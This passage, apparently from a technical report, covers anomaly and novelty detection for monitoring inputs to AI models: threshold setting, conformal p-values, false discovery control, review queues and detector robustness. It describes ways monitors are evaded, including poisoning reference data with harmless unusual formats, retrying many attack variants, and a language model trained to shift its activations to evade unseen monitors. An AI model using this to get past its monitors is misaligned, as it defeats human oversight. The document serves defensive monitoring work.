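| (0, −40), never reviewed | 40 | 4.9 |

With the same threshold, the monitor now accepts all three. The accepted region along the second axis has grown from between −5 and 5 to between about −41 and 45, because a single Gaussian can include a distant group only by stretching in both directions.

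Giving the new group its own mean, while sharing the original covariance, avoids this. Inputs at (0, 40), (0, 20) and (0, −40) would then be at distances of 0, 20 and 40 from the nearest mean. But with only 20 examples, errors in the estimated mean raise the group's average squared distance by about 5%, so the operator should check the group's false-positive rate separately.

If a reviewer mistakenly marks a harmful input as harmless, refitting lowers the novelty scores of similar attacks, just as it does for similar inputs when the reviewer is right. The table applies the earlier formula to an attack with a squared distance of 10,000.

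| Similar attacks added by mistake | Squared distance with 1,000 reference examples | Squared distance with 50,000 reference examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 909 | 8,333 |
| 5 | 196 | 5,000 |
| 20 | 50 | 2,000 |

Adding one attack to the reference set by mistake has little effect on that attack's distance score if the set is large, but removes most of the distance if the set is small. With a nearest-neighbour score and k = 1, however, an exact copy of the attack then scores zero regardless of the set's size. Reviewers should therefore be especially careful with batches of similar inputs, where one misjudgment may add many examples. The operator should also record when each example was added and by whom, so that a bad batch can be removed.

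An attacker could send harmless requests in an unusual format until the operator, correctly judging them harmless, adds that format to the reference data. The attacker could then use the format for harmful requests. Testing on harmful requests in the same format would show how much the refit reduced recall.

### Using a threshold in a new setting

Resetting the threshold after a refit works only if the calibration inputs resemble later traffic. Gao tested whether thresholds for harm probes still worked on new data. For AgentDojo, the threshold was the fifth-highest score among 100 harmless calibration cases. If new cases came from the same distribution, this threshold would keep the false positive rate below 8.9% with 95% confidence.

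The thresholds were meant to flag 10% of harmless cases. On test cases with different user tasks, the activation probe flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases (18.7%), and a monitor that combined activations with text flagged 15 (20%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%. The agent, the attack and the probe were the same as in calibration, so new user tasks within one benchmark were apparently enough to roughly double the false alarm rate. On two other datasets, activation probes with thresholds meant for 10% stayed below that rate, flagging 2.0% and 8.7% of harmless inputs.

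For a fourth dataset, which tests agents that use a web browser, Gao had only 23 independent harmless examples for calibration. Even if the true FPR were 10%, there would be a 9% chance that none of the 23 exceeded the threshold. Gao would have needed at least 29 examples to be 95% confident that the rate was below 10%. Gao therefore set no threshold, so the monitor raised no alarms and its FPR of zero doesn't measure its quality.

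The same calculation applies to each new language or product. Being 95% confident that the FPR on Swahili is below 1% would take at least 299 independent harmless conversations, about 15 times the 20 used for the refit.

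## Setting the threshold when review is limited and true anomalies are rare

An FPR of 1% is too high for most services if people have to read every alert. Suppose a service receives a million inputs a day and its reviewers can read 200 of them. Ten of the million are true anomalies, meaning harmful inputs that a person should see. At an FPR of 1% and a recall of 80%, the detector flags eight of the ten anomalies along with about 10,000 ordinary inputs. If reviewers pick 200 of each day's alerts at random, they will find a true anomaly about once every six days.

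Limiting alerts to about 200 requires an FPR near 0.02%. Recall also falls, say to 30%, but the reviewers can now read nearly every alert, so they find about three anomalies a day, almost twenty times as many as before.

### Precision and the base rate

Precision, the share of alerts that are real, depends on the recall r, the FPR f and the base rate π, which is the share of all inputs that are true anomalies:

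precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

| FPR | Recall | False alerts per day | Anomalies flagged per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 10,000 | 8 | 0.08% |
| 0.02% | 30% | 200 | 3 | 1.5% |

The odds that an alert is real are r/f times the odds that any given input is an anomaly, which here are about 1 to 100,000. In the first row r/f is 80, and in the second it is 1,500. For half the alerts to be real, r/f would have to be 100,000, which at 30% recall means three false alarms per million inputs.

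The operator can derive the threshold from the review capacity. If N inputs arrive each day, the detector raises N(πr + (1 − π)f) alerts, where π is the fraction of inputs that are anomalous, r is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate (FPR). The first term is negligible when anomalies are rare, so the FPR that fills K daily reviews is about K/N. With 200 reviews for 1,000,000 inputs, that is 0.02%. The operator then sets the threshold at the score that 0.02% of recent inputs exceed, which requires no labels. If the million inputs include ten anomalies, at most 5% of the 200 reviewed inputs can be anomalies, even with a perfect detector.

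The assumed 30% recall may be optimistic for a novelty score, because adding a Mahalanobis score in MOOD raised recall by only about one percentage point, even at a false positive rate of 0.5%.

Outlier alerts can be much more precise when the problem is common. In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012) used records from 4,486 heart-surgery patients to look for treatment decisions that were unusual for a patient's condition. A panel of 15 experts judged 222 of the alerts and found 25% to 66% worth raising, depending on the kind of decision and the strength of the outlier, with the strongest outliers at 66%. Hauskrecht and colleagues cite an estimate that medical errors affect about 6% of hospital patients, which is thousands of times the base rate in the example. They also warn that clinicians ignore alerts that are usually false,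 and that hospitals sometimes switch off the rules behind them. A reviewer who sees about 197 false alarms for every three real cases may start ignoring alerts too.

### Conformal p-values

Raw novelty scores have no natural scale. A Mahalanobis distance of 80 may be routine for one model and extreme for another. Conformal p-values replace the score with a rank. If the calibration set has n inputs, the p-value of a new input x is

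p(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1).

With 999 calibration inputs, of which four score at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. If the new input comes from the same distribution as the calibration set, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has a 0.5% chance of a p-value of 0.005 or less. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, state the general guarantee that, for an ordinary input, the probability that p ≤ t is at most t for every t between 0 and 1. An operator who wants an FPR of 0.02% can therefore flag every input with a p-value of at most 0.0002.

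The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration inputs and the new input is equally likely. This condition is weaker than independence (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*), but live traffic can still violate it. If users' topics change between January and June, a January calibration set gives no guarantee in June.

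The method requires no assumption about the detector's quality, so a valid p-value can be useless. A random score would satisfy the guarantee, but its recall would equal its FPR. At an FPR of 0.02% and ten anomalies a day, it would catch about one anomaly every 500 days.

### How many calibration inputs

With n calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a p-value threshold of 0.0002 needs at least 4,999 of them. With exactly that many, the detector flags an input only if it scores higher than all of them. The highest calibration score alone then sets the score cutoff, and a different calibration set could give a very different cutoff.

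The guarantee covers the average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. For the set actually in use, Bates and colleagues cite the result that, if scores never tie, the true FPR exactly follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is the whole number of places allowed, here (n + 1) × 0.0002. The distribution's spread relative to its mean is roughly 1/√ℓ. The table applies this to the million daily inputs.

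| Calibration inputs | Score used as the threshold | Expected daily false alerts, for the middle 90% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| 4,999 | Highest | 10 to 600 |
| 49,999 | 10th highest | 110 to 310 |
| 499,999 | 100th highest | 170 to 230 |

An operator with about 5,000 calibration inputs could therefore get a tenth of the intended workload or double it. The operator could see which from the number of alerts on the first day and adjust the threshold. But adjusting it to the observed traffic gives up the guarantee, because an excess of alerts may also mean that unusual inputs have arrived.

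Bates and colleagues adjust the p-values so that, with a chosen probability such as 90%, they are valid at every threshold at once for the operator's own calibration set. The adjustment makes each p-value larger. With 1,000 calibration inputs, an ordinary p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038. With n calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value rises from about 1/n to about 4.6/n, so a threshold of 0.0002 needs roughly 23,000 calibration inputs instead of 5,000.

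### Limiting the share of false alarms

An operator may care less about the FPR than about the share of alerts that are false, especially if each alert has a serious consequence such as suspending an account. The false discovery proportion is this share for one batch of alerts, and the false discovery rate (FDR) is its expected value. The proportion is defined as zero when there are no alerts.

The standard way to limit the FDR is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. To keep it below a level α across m inputs:

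1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/m.
3. Flag the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

For example, suppose five inputs have p-values 0.001, 0.012, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.7, and α is 0.1. The limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.1, so the procedure flags the first three. If 0.03 had been the only small p-value, its limit would have been 0.02 and the procedure would not have flagged it.

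Conformal p-values that share a calibration set are dependent. If the calibration inputs happen to have low scores, every new input looks more unusual. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure's FDR limit still holds under this kind of dependence, though again only on average over calibration sets.

With a million inputs, the procedure can flag ten of them at α = 0.1 only if all ten p-values are at most 10 × 0.1/1,000,000, or one in a million. P-values that small require about a million calibration inputs, and each flagged input must score higher than all of them. With only 5,000 calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0002, so the procedure flags nothing unless at least 2,000 inputs outscore the entire calibration set, compared with about 200 on an ordinary day.

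A million calibration inputs from live traffic would also include about ten true anomalies. These hardly affect the 0.02% threshold, since only about three would be among the 200 highest scores. At one in a million, a single anomaly can have the top score and set the threshold, and the monitor would then miss every later anomaly that scores lower. *DQS* (Correia, Goos and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in industrial monitoring, where anomalies in unlabelled validation data push the threshold too high. The operator can have people read just the few hundred highest-scoring calibration inputs and remove the harmful ones, because inputs with lower scores don't affect such a strict threshold.

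FDR control at 10% is therefore a poor fit for the review queue in the example. About 98.5% of the roughly 203 alerts a day are expected to be false, but finding three real cases may still justify reviewing them all. A strict FDR limit makes more sense for automatic actions that no person checks first.

Benign novelty also counts as a correct discovery under the limit, because the input did not come from the calibration distribution. If the calibration set contains no Swahili, the false alarms on Swahili described earlier would all count as correct. At 0.1% of traffic, they would still add almost 1,000 alerts a day, nearly five times the review capacity.

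### Bounds on the alerts actually raised

An FDR of 10% is an average, so it allows nine days with no false alerts and a tenth on which every alert is false. The limit also fails if the operator chooses α after seeing the results. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) addresses both problems by giving an upper bound on the realised false discovery proportion at every threshold. All the bounds hold together with a chosen probability, such as 90%, so the operator can pick any threshold after inspecting the alerts.

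The method relies on the fact that the joint distribution of p-values for ordinary inputs depends only on ranks. A computer can therefore simulate it with random numbers, without knowing anything about the detector or the data:

1. Draw random numbers to stand for the n calibration scores and the m new scores, and compute the m p-values.
2. Repeat this many times, and find a curve that the share of p-values at or below t stays under, for all t at once, in 90% of the simulations.
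3. Multiply the curve's height at t by m to bound the number of false alerts, then divide by the number of inputs actually flagged.

The bound on false alerts can be tightened in two ways. Loosening a threshold to flag 50 more inputs adds at most 50 false alerts, so the bound at the looser threshold need not exceed the bound at the stricter one by more than 50. Estimating how many of the new inputs are ordinary also tightens the bound, but this helps little when nearly all of them are.

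In a simulation with 1,000 calibration inputs and 1,000 new inputs, 10% of them outliers, the bounds held at every threshold in 96% of 100 trials, against a target of 90%. Song and colleagues then simulated an analyst who keeps raising the Benjamini–Hochberg level until the method selects at least 5% of a set of candidate drugs. The final level understated the true share of false selections, but the new bound remained valid. The tradeoff is that the bound is loose at any single threshold. It also doesn't cover a change in the distribution of ordinary inputs.

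On an ordinary day in the example, the bound would not help, because it would allow all 203 alerts to be false. The number of false alerts varies by about 14 from day to day by chance, so three real anomalies can't be detected from the total. The method is more informative when the number of alerts jumps. If 1,203 inputs pass the threshold and the simulation gives an upper bound of 260 false alerts, at most 22% of the alerts are ordinary inputs. At least 943 are then of a new kind, although they may still be harmless.

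### Fixed threshold, daily queue or cost

The simplest rule keeps the threshold fixed, so the number of alerts varies. A daily queue instead takes the 200 highest scores, however high or low they are. On an ordinary day the two rules select almost the same inputs, but when high scores surge, the fixed threshold flags more than 200.

| Day | Alerts above the fixed threshold | Real anomalies among them | Real anomalies in 200 random reviews |
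|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 203 | 3 | 3 |
| 1,000 harmless inputs in a new format, all flagged | 1,203 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 extra attacks, 30% flagged | 503 | 303 | 120 |

With a fixed threshold, the alert count shows that something has changed before anyone reads an alert, but the reviewers can't keep up. A daily queue keeps the workload constant, but if the 1,000 harmless inputs all score higher than the true anomalies, they fill the queue and the reviewers find no anomalies. During the attack, the queue still holds 200 inputs, so its size doesn't reveal the hundreds more attacks below the cutoff. An operator who uses a queue should therefore track the score of its last entry, which rises sharply in a surge.

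A daily queue also adds delay, because the operator can't know the day's 200 highest scores until the day is over. Taking the eight highest each hour shortens the wait but wastes reviews in quiet hours.

An operator can set the threshold by comparing the cost of reviews with the cost of missed anomalies. Suppose a review costs $5. The 203 alerts at the strict threshold then cost about $1,000 a day, or $340 per anomaly found. Loosening the FPR from 0.02% to 1% adds about 9,800 alerts and finds five more anomalies, at $9,800 per additional anomaly. That is worthwhile if missing an anomaly costs more than $9,800 and the operator can hire enough reviewers. In general, the operator should review an input if its probability of being harmful exceeds the cost of a review divided by the cost of a miss.

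Perini, Giannuzzi and Davis (2023), in *How to Allocate your Label Budget?*, use a similar cost function, with separate costs for false positives, misses and cases the detector declines to decide. They note that declining is worthwhile only if it costs less than always predicting "normal", which has an average cost per input equal to the cost of a miss times the base rate. By the same reasoning, reading all million inputs at $5 each would be worthwhile only if a miss cost more than $500,000.

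During an attack, inputs at every novelty score are more likely to be harmful, so a rule that weighs the expected damage from a miss against the effort of a review sends more inputs to reviewers when they are busiest. During a harmless surge it sends fewer, but only after reviewers have read enough of the new inputs for the operator to update the probabilities. Until then, it behaves like a fixed threshold. If the operator can't add reviewers, the best use of the 200 review places is again a queue, ranked by the probability of harm times the damage a miss would cause.

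### Cheap checks before expensive ones

A second automated monitor can read far more alerts than people can. Suppose a language model reads the 10,008 daily alerts that the novelty score produces at the loose threshold. If it keeps six of the eight anomalies and 2% of the false alerts, the reviewers receive 206 inputs a day. They find six anomalies a day, twice as many as with the strict threshold, and the language model reads only 1% of the traffic.

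The first stage adds little delay. In *SCOPE*, the study of requests outside a service's scope, Li and colleagues found that a model took 9.6 milliseconds to process an input, and 10.0 milliseconds with a Mahalanobis score added.

The second stage's 2% FPR has to hold for inputs that the first stage flagged, which may be harder than ordinary ones. For example, a strange but harmless file format could trigger false alerts from both monitors. If the language model flags 2% of ordinary traffic but 10% of the first stage's false alerts, the reviewers receive 1,000 inputs instead of 200. The second stage should therefore be calibrated on harmless inputs that the first stage flagged. Collecting 5,000 of them takes about 500,000 ordinary inputs, but the language model has to process only the 5,000. About 100 of their scores lie above the 2% threshold, enough to estimate the FPR to within about 10%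 of its value.

Later stages cannot recover the two anomalies that the first stage misses, so the first stage should be loose and pass on any input with a high harm score or a high novelty score. The cascades of McKenzie and colleagues and of Kramár and colleagues escalate only inputs with ambiguous harm scores. They would need to escalate inputs with high novelty scores as well.

### Grouping duplicate alerts

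Many alerts may be near-duplicates. If 150 of the day's 203 alerts come from one customer's automated test, reviewers need to read only a few of those 150. Grouping inputs with nearly identical text or activations would free almost 150 review slots for the inputs with the next-highest scores, raising the FPR that reviewers can handle from 0.02% to about 0.035%. Reviewers should still check several random members of a large group, since an attacker could hide one harmful request among many harmless ones that look similar.

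The operator can also group inputs by account before computing p-values. If there are 10,000 accounts to test instead of a million inputs, flagging ten accounts with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at α = 0.1 requires p-values of at most one in 10,000. About 10,000 calibration accounts are then enough, if the operator computes their scores in the same way as those of the tested accounts.

Grouping makes recall look better, so false alarms have to be counted by group too. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* that a popular metric does little to prevent random alarms from scoring well. The metric counts a whole anomalous period as detected if the detector flags any moment within it. Random alarms can score well on conversations in the same way, because every extra message gives them another chance to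 count as a detection, as with the ten-attempt groups in Gao's test. For a daily queue, a better measure is the share of the top K alerts that are real anomalies, which is about 1.5% for K = 200 in the example.

### Testing a stream of inputs

Many strange inputs from the same source suggest a new use or an attack, even if each one alone may mean little. Fisher's test, a standard method, checks a whole batch at once by adding up the logarithms of its p-values. Bates and colleagues show that it gives too many false alarms with conformal p-values, because they all depend on the same calibration set. With three times as many new inputs as calibration inputs, a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 20.5% of the time. For a million inputs and 5,000 calibration inputs, their formula gives about 45%. An operator who ran a test of that size daily with an unlucky calibration set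 would get a false alarm almost every day. The paper also derives a correction that makes the test valid.

*SCOPE* uses a different test, which needs only a gate that accepts or rejects each input. The paper calibrates the gate's threshold on supported requests alone. If the target is to reject a share ε of supported requests, calibrating on M requests keeps the true rate at or below ε + 1/(M + 1) on average. Li and colleagues set ε to 5%. Across five datasets, the gates rejected between 1.1% and 8.6% of supported requests, so a single gate's rejection rate can be far from its target.

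The stream test then compares the baseline rate b, at which the gate should reject ordinary requests, with an alternative rate a, chosen in advance, that would indicate a real change. The evidence starts at 1. Each rejection multiplies it by a/b, and each acceptance multiplies it by (1 − a)/(1 − b). With b = 0.05 and a = 0.5, a rejection multiplies the evidence by 10 and an acceptance by about 0.53.

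| Decisions so far | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Reject | 10 |
| Reject, accept | 5.3 |
| Reject, accept, reject | 53 |
| Reject, accept, reject, reject | 526 |

If the gate's true rejection rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.526 = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the evidence ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%. The operator can check after every input and stop at any time without weakening this limit, which most statistical tests don't allow.

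The choice of a determines how subtle a change the test can detect. With a = 0.5, the evidence grows in the long run only if the gate rejects more than about 22% of inputs. Li and colleagues used a = 0.3 in their experiments, which gives multipliers of 6 and 0.74 and lowers this rate to about 15%. The Mahalanobis gate rejected only 18% of the unsupported banking requests, so the evidence would usually have shrunk with a = 0.5, but with a = 0.3 the stream test detected the change in 76% of streams.

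The 1% limit assumes that the true rejection rate for ordinary inputs is no higher than the baseline. If the true rate is 6% instead of the baseline 5%, the limit roughly doubles to 2%. An error of this size is realistic because the rate typically varies by about one percentage point with 500 calibration inputs. In a control test with only ordinary film-review sentences, the gate based on a linear readout rejected 6% and gave false alarms in 2% of streams, although the variation between runs was just as large.

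The stream test would not reveal ten anomalies among the million daily inputs, because they raise the share flagged only from 0.0200% to 0.0203%. It is more useful for a single account or a new tool. A loose 5% gate is practical for this test because its rejections only update a running total, so people don't have to read 50,000 inputs. Testing many accounts requires a stricter limit. With 50,000 accounts, a 1% limit allows up to 500 false alarms. Raising the required evidence from 100 to 10,000 lowers that maximum to five. At a = 0.5, four rejections in a row would still be enough to reach 10,000.

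Li and colleagues made their streams by shuffling recorded inputs, so the results don't show how well the test works on traffic that changes over the day or with users who adapt to being rejected. The paraphrased banking requests also triggered the Mahalanobis version every time, even though the service supports them.

### Estimating what the detector misses

Reviewing alerts measures precision but doesn't reveal the seven anomalies a day that score below the threshold. To estimate misses, reviewers have to read some inputs the detector did not flag. A 5% random sample, as in the earlier example from Vishwakarma and colleagues, would be 50,000 inputs a day.

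Suppose the operator uses 20 of the 200 daily reviews to check a purely random sample of unflagged inputs. The sample would include an anomaly about once in 20 years. After a year without finding any, the operator could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 410 anomalies a day go unflagged. Such a sample can reveal a large failure, such as many attacks that the monitor fails to detect, but it can't measure recall.

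Sampling just below the threshold is more efficient. The 9,800 or so inputs with scores between the strict and loose thresholds include five of the seven missed anomalies. Twenty random reviews a day from this band would find one about every 98 days. Each reviewed input represents about 490 in the band, so one find in 98 days gives an estimate of five misses a day. The other two anomalies score in the ordinary range, so this sample will never include them. The operator can also insert known attacks into the traffic and count how many the detector flags. This is much quicker, but it doesn't measure recall for new kinds of attack.

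### Dividing labels between training and thresholds

The operator can use the label from each review to retrain the monitor or to check its threshold. Perini and colleagues explain why the same labels don't serve both purposes well. The most useful labels for training are usually those of inputs near the decision boundary, where the detector is least certain. These inputs are harder than typical ones, so they give a biased estimate of the error rate. An operator who sets the threshold by measured performance therefore needs labels from a random sample of inputs.

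Their method, BALLAD, divides the labeling budget in rounds. It begins with one batch of labels for training the detector and one for setting the threshold, and measures how much each changed the detector's outputs. It assigns the next batch to whichever use brought the larger change, updates that measurement and repeats. Perini and colleagues tested this on 18 datasets, with 15 batches totalling 30% of the training set. The average penalty per test example was 0.043, compared with 0.055 when all labels went to training and 0.054 when all went to the threshold.

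The best way to divide labels between training the detector and setting the threshold depended on the detector. On three datasets where the detector was inaccurate and couldn't learn much from labels, using all of them to set the threshold worked best. On five others, BALLAD did about as well as or worse than using all the labels for training, because the detector was already good. BALLAD rewards change even when it isn't an improvement, so it can assign more labels to training after a batch that made the detector worse.

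The method would need changes for the review queue. Its threshold determines when to withhold judgement on ambiguous inputs, and Perini and colleagues deliberately avoid withholding judgement on novel ones, since that would exclude the anomalies themselves. Anomalies also made up between 0.2% and 10% of their datasets, at least 200 times the rate in the example. A random sample of 1,000 inputs from the service would probably contain no anomalies, so it could help estimate the FPR but not the recall. A capacity-based threshold needs only unlabelled scores, so most labels can go to training.

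A few labels may still improve a threshold where anomalies are more common. Correia and colleagues set thresholds for simulated recordings of a car's powertrain, asking an expert to label one to ten recordings at a time. They report that every method of choosing the recordings gave a better threshold than the one set without labels, even when some labels were wrong.

For training, the operator should also avoid using all 200 reviews on one kind of input. In *Deep Anomaly Detection under Labeling Budget Constraints*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2023) choose inputs one at a time, favouring those far from everything already labelled. They prove that a detector that ranks the labelled inputs correctly by a margin of 2δλ also ranks the unlabelled ones correctly. Here δ is the largest distance from an unlabelled input to its nearest labelled one of the same type, and λ is the most the score can change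 per unit of distance. Spreading the labels out makes δ smaller, which reduces the margin the detector needs.

They also show how to estimate the share of anomalies from labels chosen in this way. They weight each label by the frequency of its score in the whole dataset divided by that score's frequency among the labelled inputs. Suppose high-scoring inputs make up 1% of traffic but 50 of the 100 labelled inputs, and five of those 50 are the only anomalies found. The raw share is 5%. Each high-scoring label has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, so the corrected estimate is 0.1%. The correction assumes that the score alone determines whether an input is an anomaly, which is false for harmful inputs with ordinary scores.

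## Harmful inputs whose activations look typical

A threshold on a novelty score divides activation space into a region the detector accepts and a region it flags. Any input whose activations fall in the accepted region passes, regardless of its content. The operator can't shrink this region much, because at an FPR of 1% the region has to contain 99% of ordinary traffic.

### The shape of the accepted region

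With a Mahalanobis score, the accepted region is an ellipsoid centred on the training mean. It extends the same number of standard deviations in every principal direction, so it is longest in the directions in which the training data vary most. In the earlier example with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, a threshold of 3 accepts points up to 6 units from the mean along the first axis and 1.5 units along the second.

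In high dimensions, an input can move far in a single direction and stay inside the ellipsoid. In the earlier 4,096-dimensional example, the squared distance averages 4,096, and a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary inputs is about 4,310. Because the difference is 214, an average input can move 14 standard deviations in one direction without being flagged.

How much a change in the activations adds to the distance depends on its direction. In the image network that Kamoi and Kobayashi studied, the nine directions of largest variance held about 70% of the total variance, and the other 503 held the rest. The average variance was therefore about 130 times higher in those nine directions, so a change of a given size typically adds far less to the squared distance there. The nine directions also carried nearly all the information about the label, so a change that strongly affects the classifier's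 output can add very little to the distance.

A monitor's harm score should respond to changes in those directions even if the novelty score doesn't. Inputs that pass both checks lie inside the ellipsoid and on the safe side of the monitor's decision boundary.

### Three ways into the region

A harmful input can have typical activations by accident. A request to transfer money may have the same wording whether the account belongs to the customer's landlord or to a thief, so its activations are ordinary in both cases. The nearest-neighbour guarantee described earlier does not apply here, because it assumes that every outlier lies more than a known distance from every ordinary input. The conformal limit on false alarms still holds, because it applies only to ordinary inputs.

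Someone may also choose an input because it gets past the monitor. Such an input is not exchangeable with the calibration data, so the conformal guarantee does not apply to its p-value. Recall on past attacks then poorly predicts recall on the next one. The limit on false alarms can also fail if someone fills the review queue with harmless inputs chosen to look unusual.

Repeated attempts make a miss more likely. If a detector has a 90% chance of catching each variant of an attack, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 20 variants passes is 88%. But the detector flags nine variants on average before the first one passes, so an operator who counts flags per account has a good chance of noticing the attempt.

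Third, the monitored model's own activations may shift. *Neural Chameleons* (2025) trained a language model to shift its activations to evade monitors it had never encountered. All the activation-based scores assume that the model converts text into activations the same way for reference data and live traffic. If it doesn't, neither a calibration set nor a distance-preserving network helps, because the two sets of activations are no longer comparable.

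### How far detectors for images fell

In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) tested four of the strongest image detectors of the time on distinguishing CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images. Three used a large vision transformer. The fourth used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to compare each image with the names of familiar and unfamiliar categories. The table shows the AUROCs before and after imperceptible changes to the unfamiliar images.

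| Detector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.943 | 0.275 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.980 | 0.413 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.971 | 0.718 |
| CLIP | 0.947 | below 0.10 |

People score about 0.96 on this task, so the Mahalanobis detector started slightly above human performance. Every detector except the relative distance tended to rate the altered images as more familiar than ordinary ones. The "after" figures come from 128 images and a simple search, so a more thorough search could have lowered them further.

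The relative distance held up best here, but it lost most of its advantage when the unfamiliar images were house numbers. It is also little use to a monitor with only two labels, as shown earlier. The exact figures don't carry over to text, which has no equivalent of an invisible change to a pixel, though a writer can express the same request in many ways.

### Smoothing the score

Training a classifier to resist altered inputs doesn't automatically protect its novelty score. *HALO* (2025) uses a two-dimensional example to argue that protecting the score requires training on altered versions of both the familiar data and a set of outliers. An operator who has no good examples of outliers can't train the classifier this way.

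*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) introduces ROSS, a method that avoids retraining. ROSS adds random noise to 25 copies of an input and takes the median of their novelty scores. A small change to the input that sharply alters its own score should have less effect on the median score of the noisy copies. If the median already indicates a familiar input, ROSS treats the input as even more familiar when the copies' scores agree closely.

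The table shows the AUROC of a score based on the entropy of a CIFAR-10 classifier's output. The last two columns are for unfamiliar images altered to look familiar, each with a different limit on how much a pixel can change.

| Noise level | Unaltered images | Changes up to 4/255 | Changes up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.557 | 0.189 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.667 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.716 | 0.543 |
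| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.572 | 0.505 |

Without smoothing, the AUROC was 0.241 at the smaller limit and 0.035 at the larger one. Smoothing therefore greatly improves detection, but the best result at the larger limit is still close to chance, and more noise makes the detector worse on unaltered images.

ROSS also protected about as well when ordinary images were altered to look unfamiliar. This matters for a review queue, and some defences protect in only one direction. On CIFAR-100, an earlier method called PRO raised the AUROC from 0.329 to 0.388 when ordinary images were altered to look unfamiliar, but lowered it from 0.304 to 0.284 when unfamiliar images were altered to look ordinary.

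Most of the benefit probably comes from the median. Stoica and colleagues found that scores on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet varied less around unfamiliar images than around familiar ones, the opposite of what they expected. Agreement between the copies added almost nothing to the median's performance. The team reports that using 25 copies increased the delay only 1.2-fold because the hardware processed them in parallel. A busy language-model service would still need the compute for 25 passes.

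### Several signals, layers or encoders

Another defence is to require an input to look ordinary in several ways at once. Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, combine three signals from one image classifier:

- the overall size of the logits, after subtracting each class's usual level
- an estimate of how small a change in the late features would erase the classifier's preference for its top answer
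- how much the class probabilities change when the image is mirrored or cropped

The combined score gives more weight to whichever signal is furthest outside its usual range. On images altered to fool only the classifier, it had the highest average AUROC of 16 detectors on all four networks tested. When Gursoy and Mansard altered the images to evade the detector as well, 86% to 99% were both misclassified and undetected at an FPR of 5%. The three signals come from the same network, and some inputs evidently look typical on all three while still changing the network's answer.

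Scoring several layers has a similar weakness. To pass, an input must fall inside every layer's accepted region, so adding layers shrinks the combined region if the thresholds stay the same. But the operator may have to loosen the thresholds to keep the overall false positive rate at 1%. The layers are also not independent checks, because the network computes each one from the layer before it.

A novelty score from a separate encoder, such as the embedding models in T3, depends only on the text, so a monitored model can't change the score by shifting its activations unless it also changes what it writes. The score still won't flag harmful text that is itself typical.

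The closest evidence comes from Fort's test of two image networks, using images adapted to the networks' average score. Under Mahalanobis distance, the networks' separate AUROCs fell to 0.56 and 0.55, while the AUROC of the average fell to 0.69. Under the relative distance, the AUROC of the average fell from 0.98 to 0.79. The paper reports this drop as 9.05 points, but its own figures give 19.05. Both networks were trained on similar data, and more varied encoders might do better. Neither this test nor those of ROSS and TriScore used text.

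### What a certificate covers

A certified detector comes with a proof that no change to the input within a stated limit can push its score past a stated value. Early guarantees of this kind applied only to inputs far from the training data. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) extended them to inputs near individual unfamiliar images, though its classifiers were less accurate than ordinary ones.

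Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, restored the accuracy by splitting the work between two networks. An ordinary network classifies the image, and a small one estimates the probability q that the image is familiar. With K classes, the final probability of a class is

q × (the classifier's probability) + (1 − q)/K.

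The proof only has to bound q, which it does by tracking the range of possible values through the small network. If a unit computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1, and the next layer starts from that range. If the final range shows that q is at most 0.2 and there are ten classes, no class can have a probability above 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28, however confident the classifier is.

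A network trained on nine kinds of animal detected photographs of aircraft with an AUROC of 0.998. Meinke and colleagues prove that this AUROC stays at or above 0.674 when each pixel of the photographs may change by up to 1% of its range. The most damaging changes they found lowered it to 0.679, so no allowed change could lower it by more than another 0.005. In the same test, the AUROC of an ordinary network trained with outlier exposure fell from 0.997 to 0.004.

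The guarantee covers only small changes to each unfamiliar test image, not images of the same object from another angle or altered versions of familiar images. Training the small network also requires a suitable collection of outliers. Most importantly for an operator, the guarantee limits how far AUROC can fall, but Meinke and colleagues found that no existing method, including theirs, could prove a useful limit on errors at a fixed threshold.

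Larger changes are harder to certify. According to *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022), certified detectors aren't competitive with those trained on altered images when the limit on changes is 8/255, about three times the limit in the aircraft test. Certifying a detector for text would also require defining which rewordings count as small changes, and a request can keep its meaning even when every word is different.

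### Certifying the response

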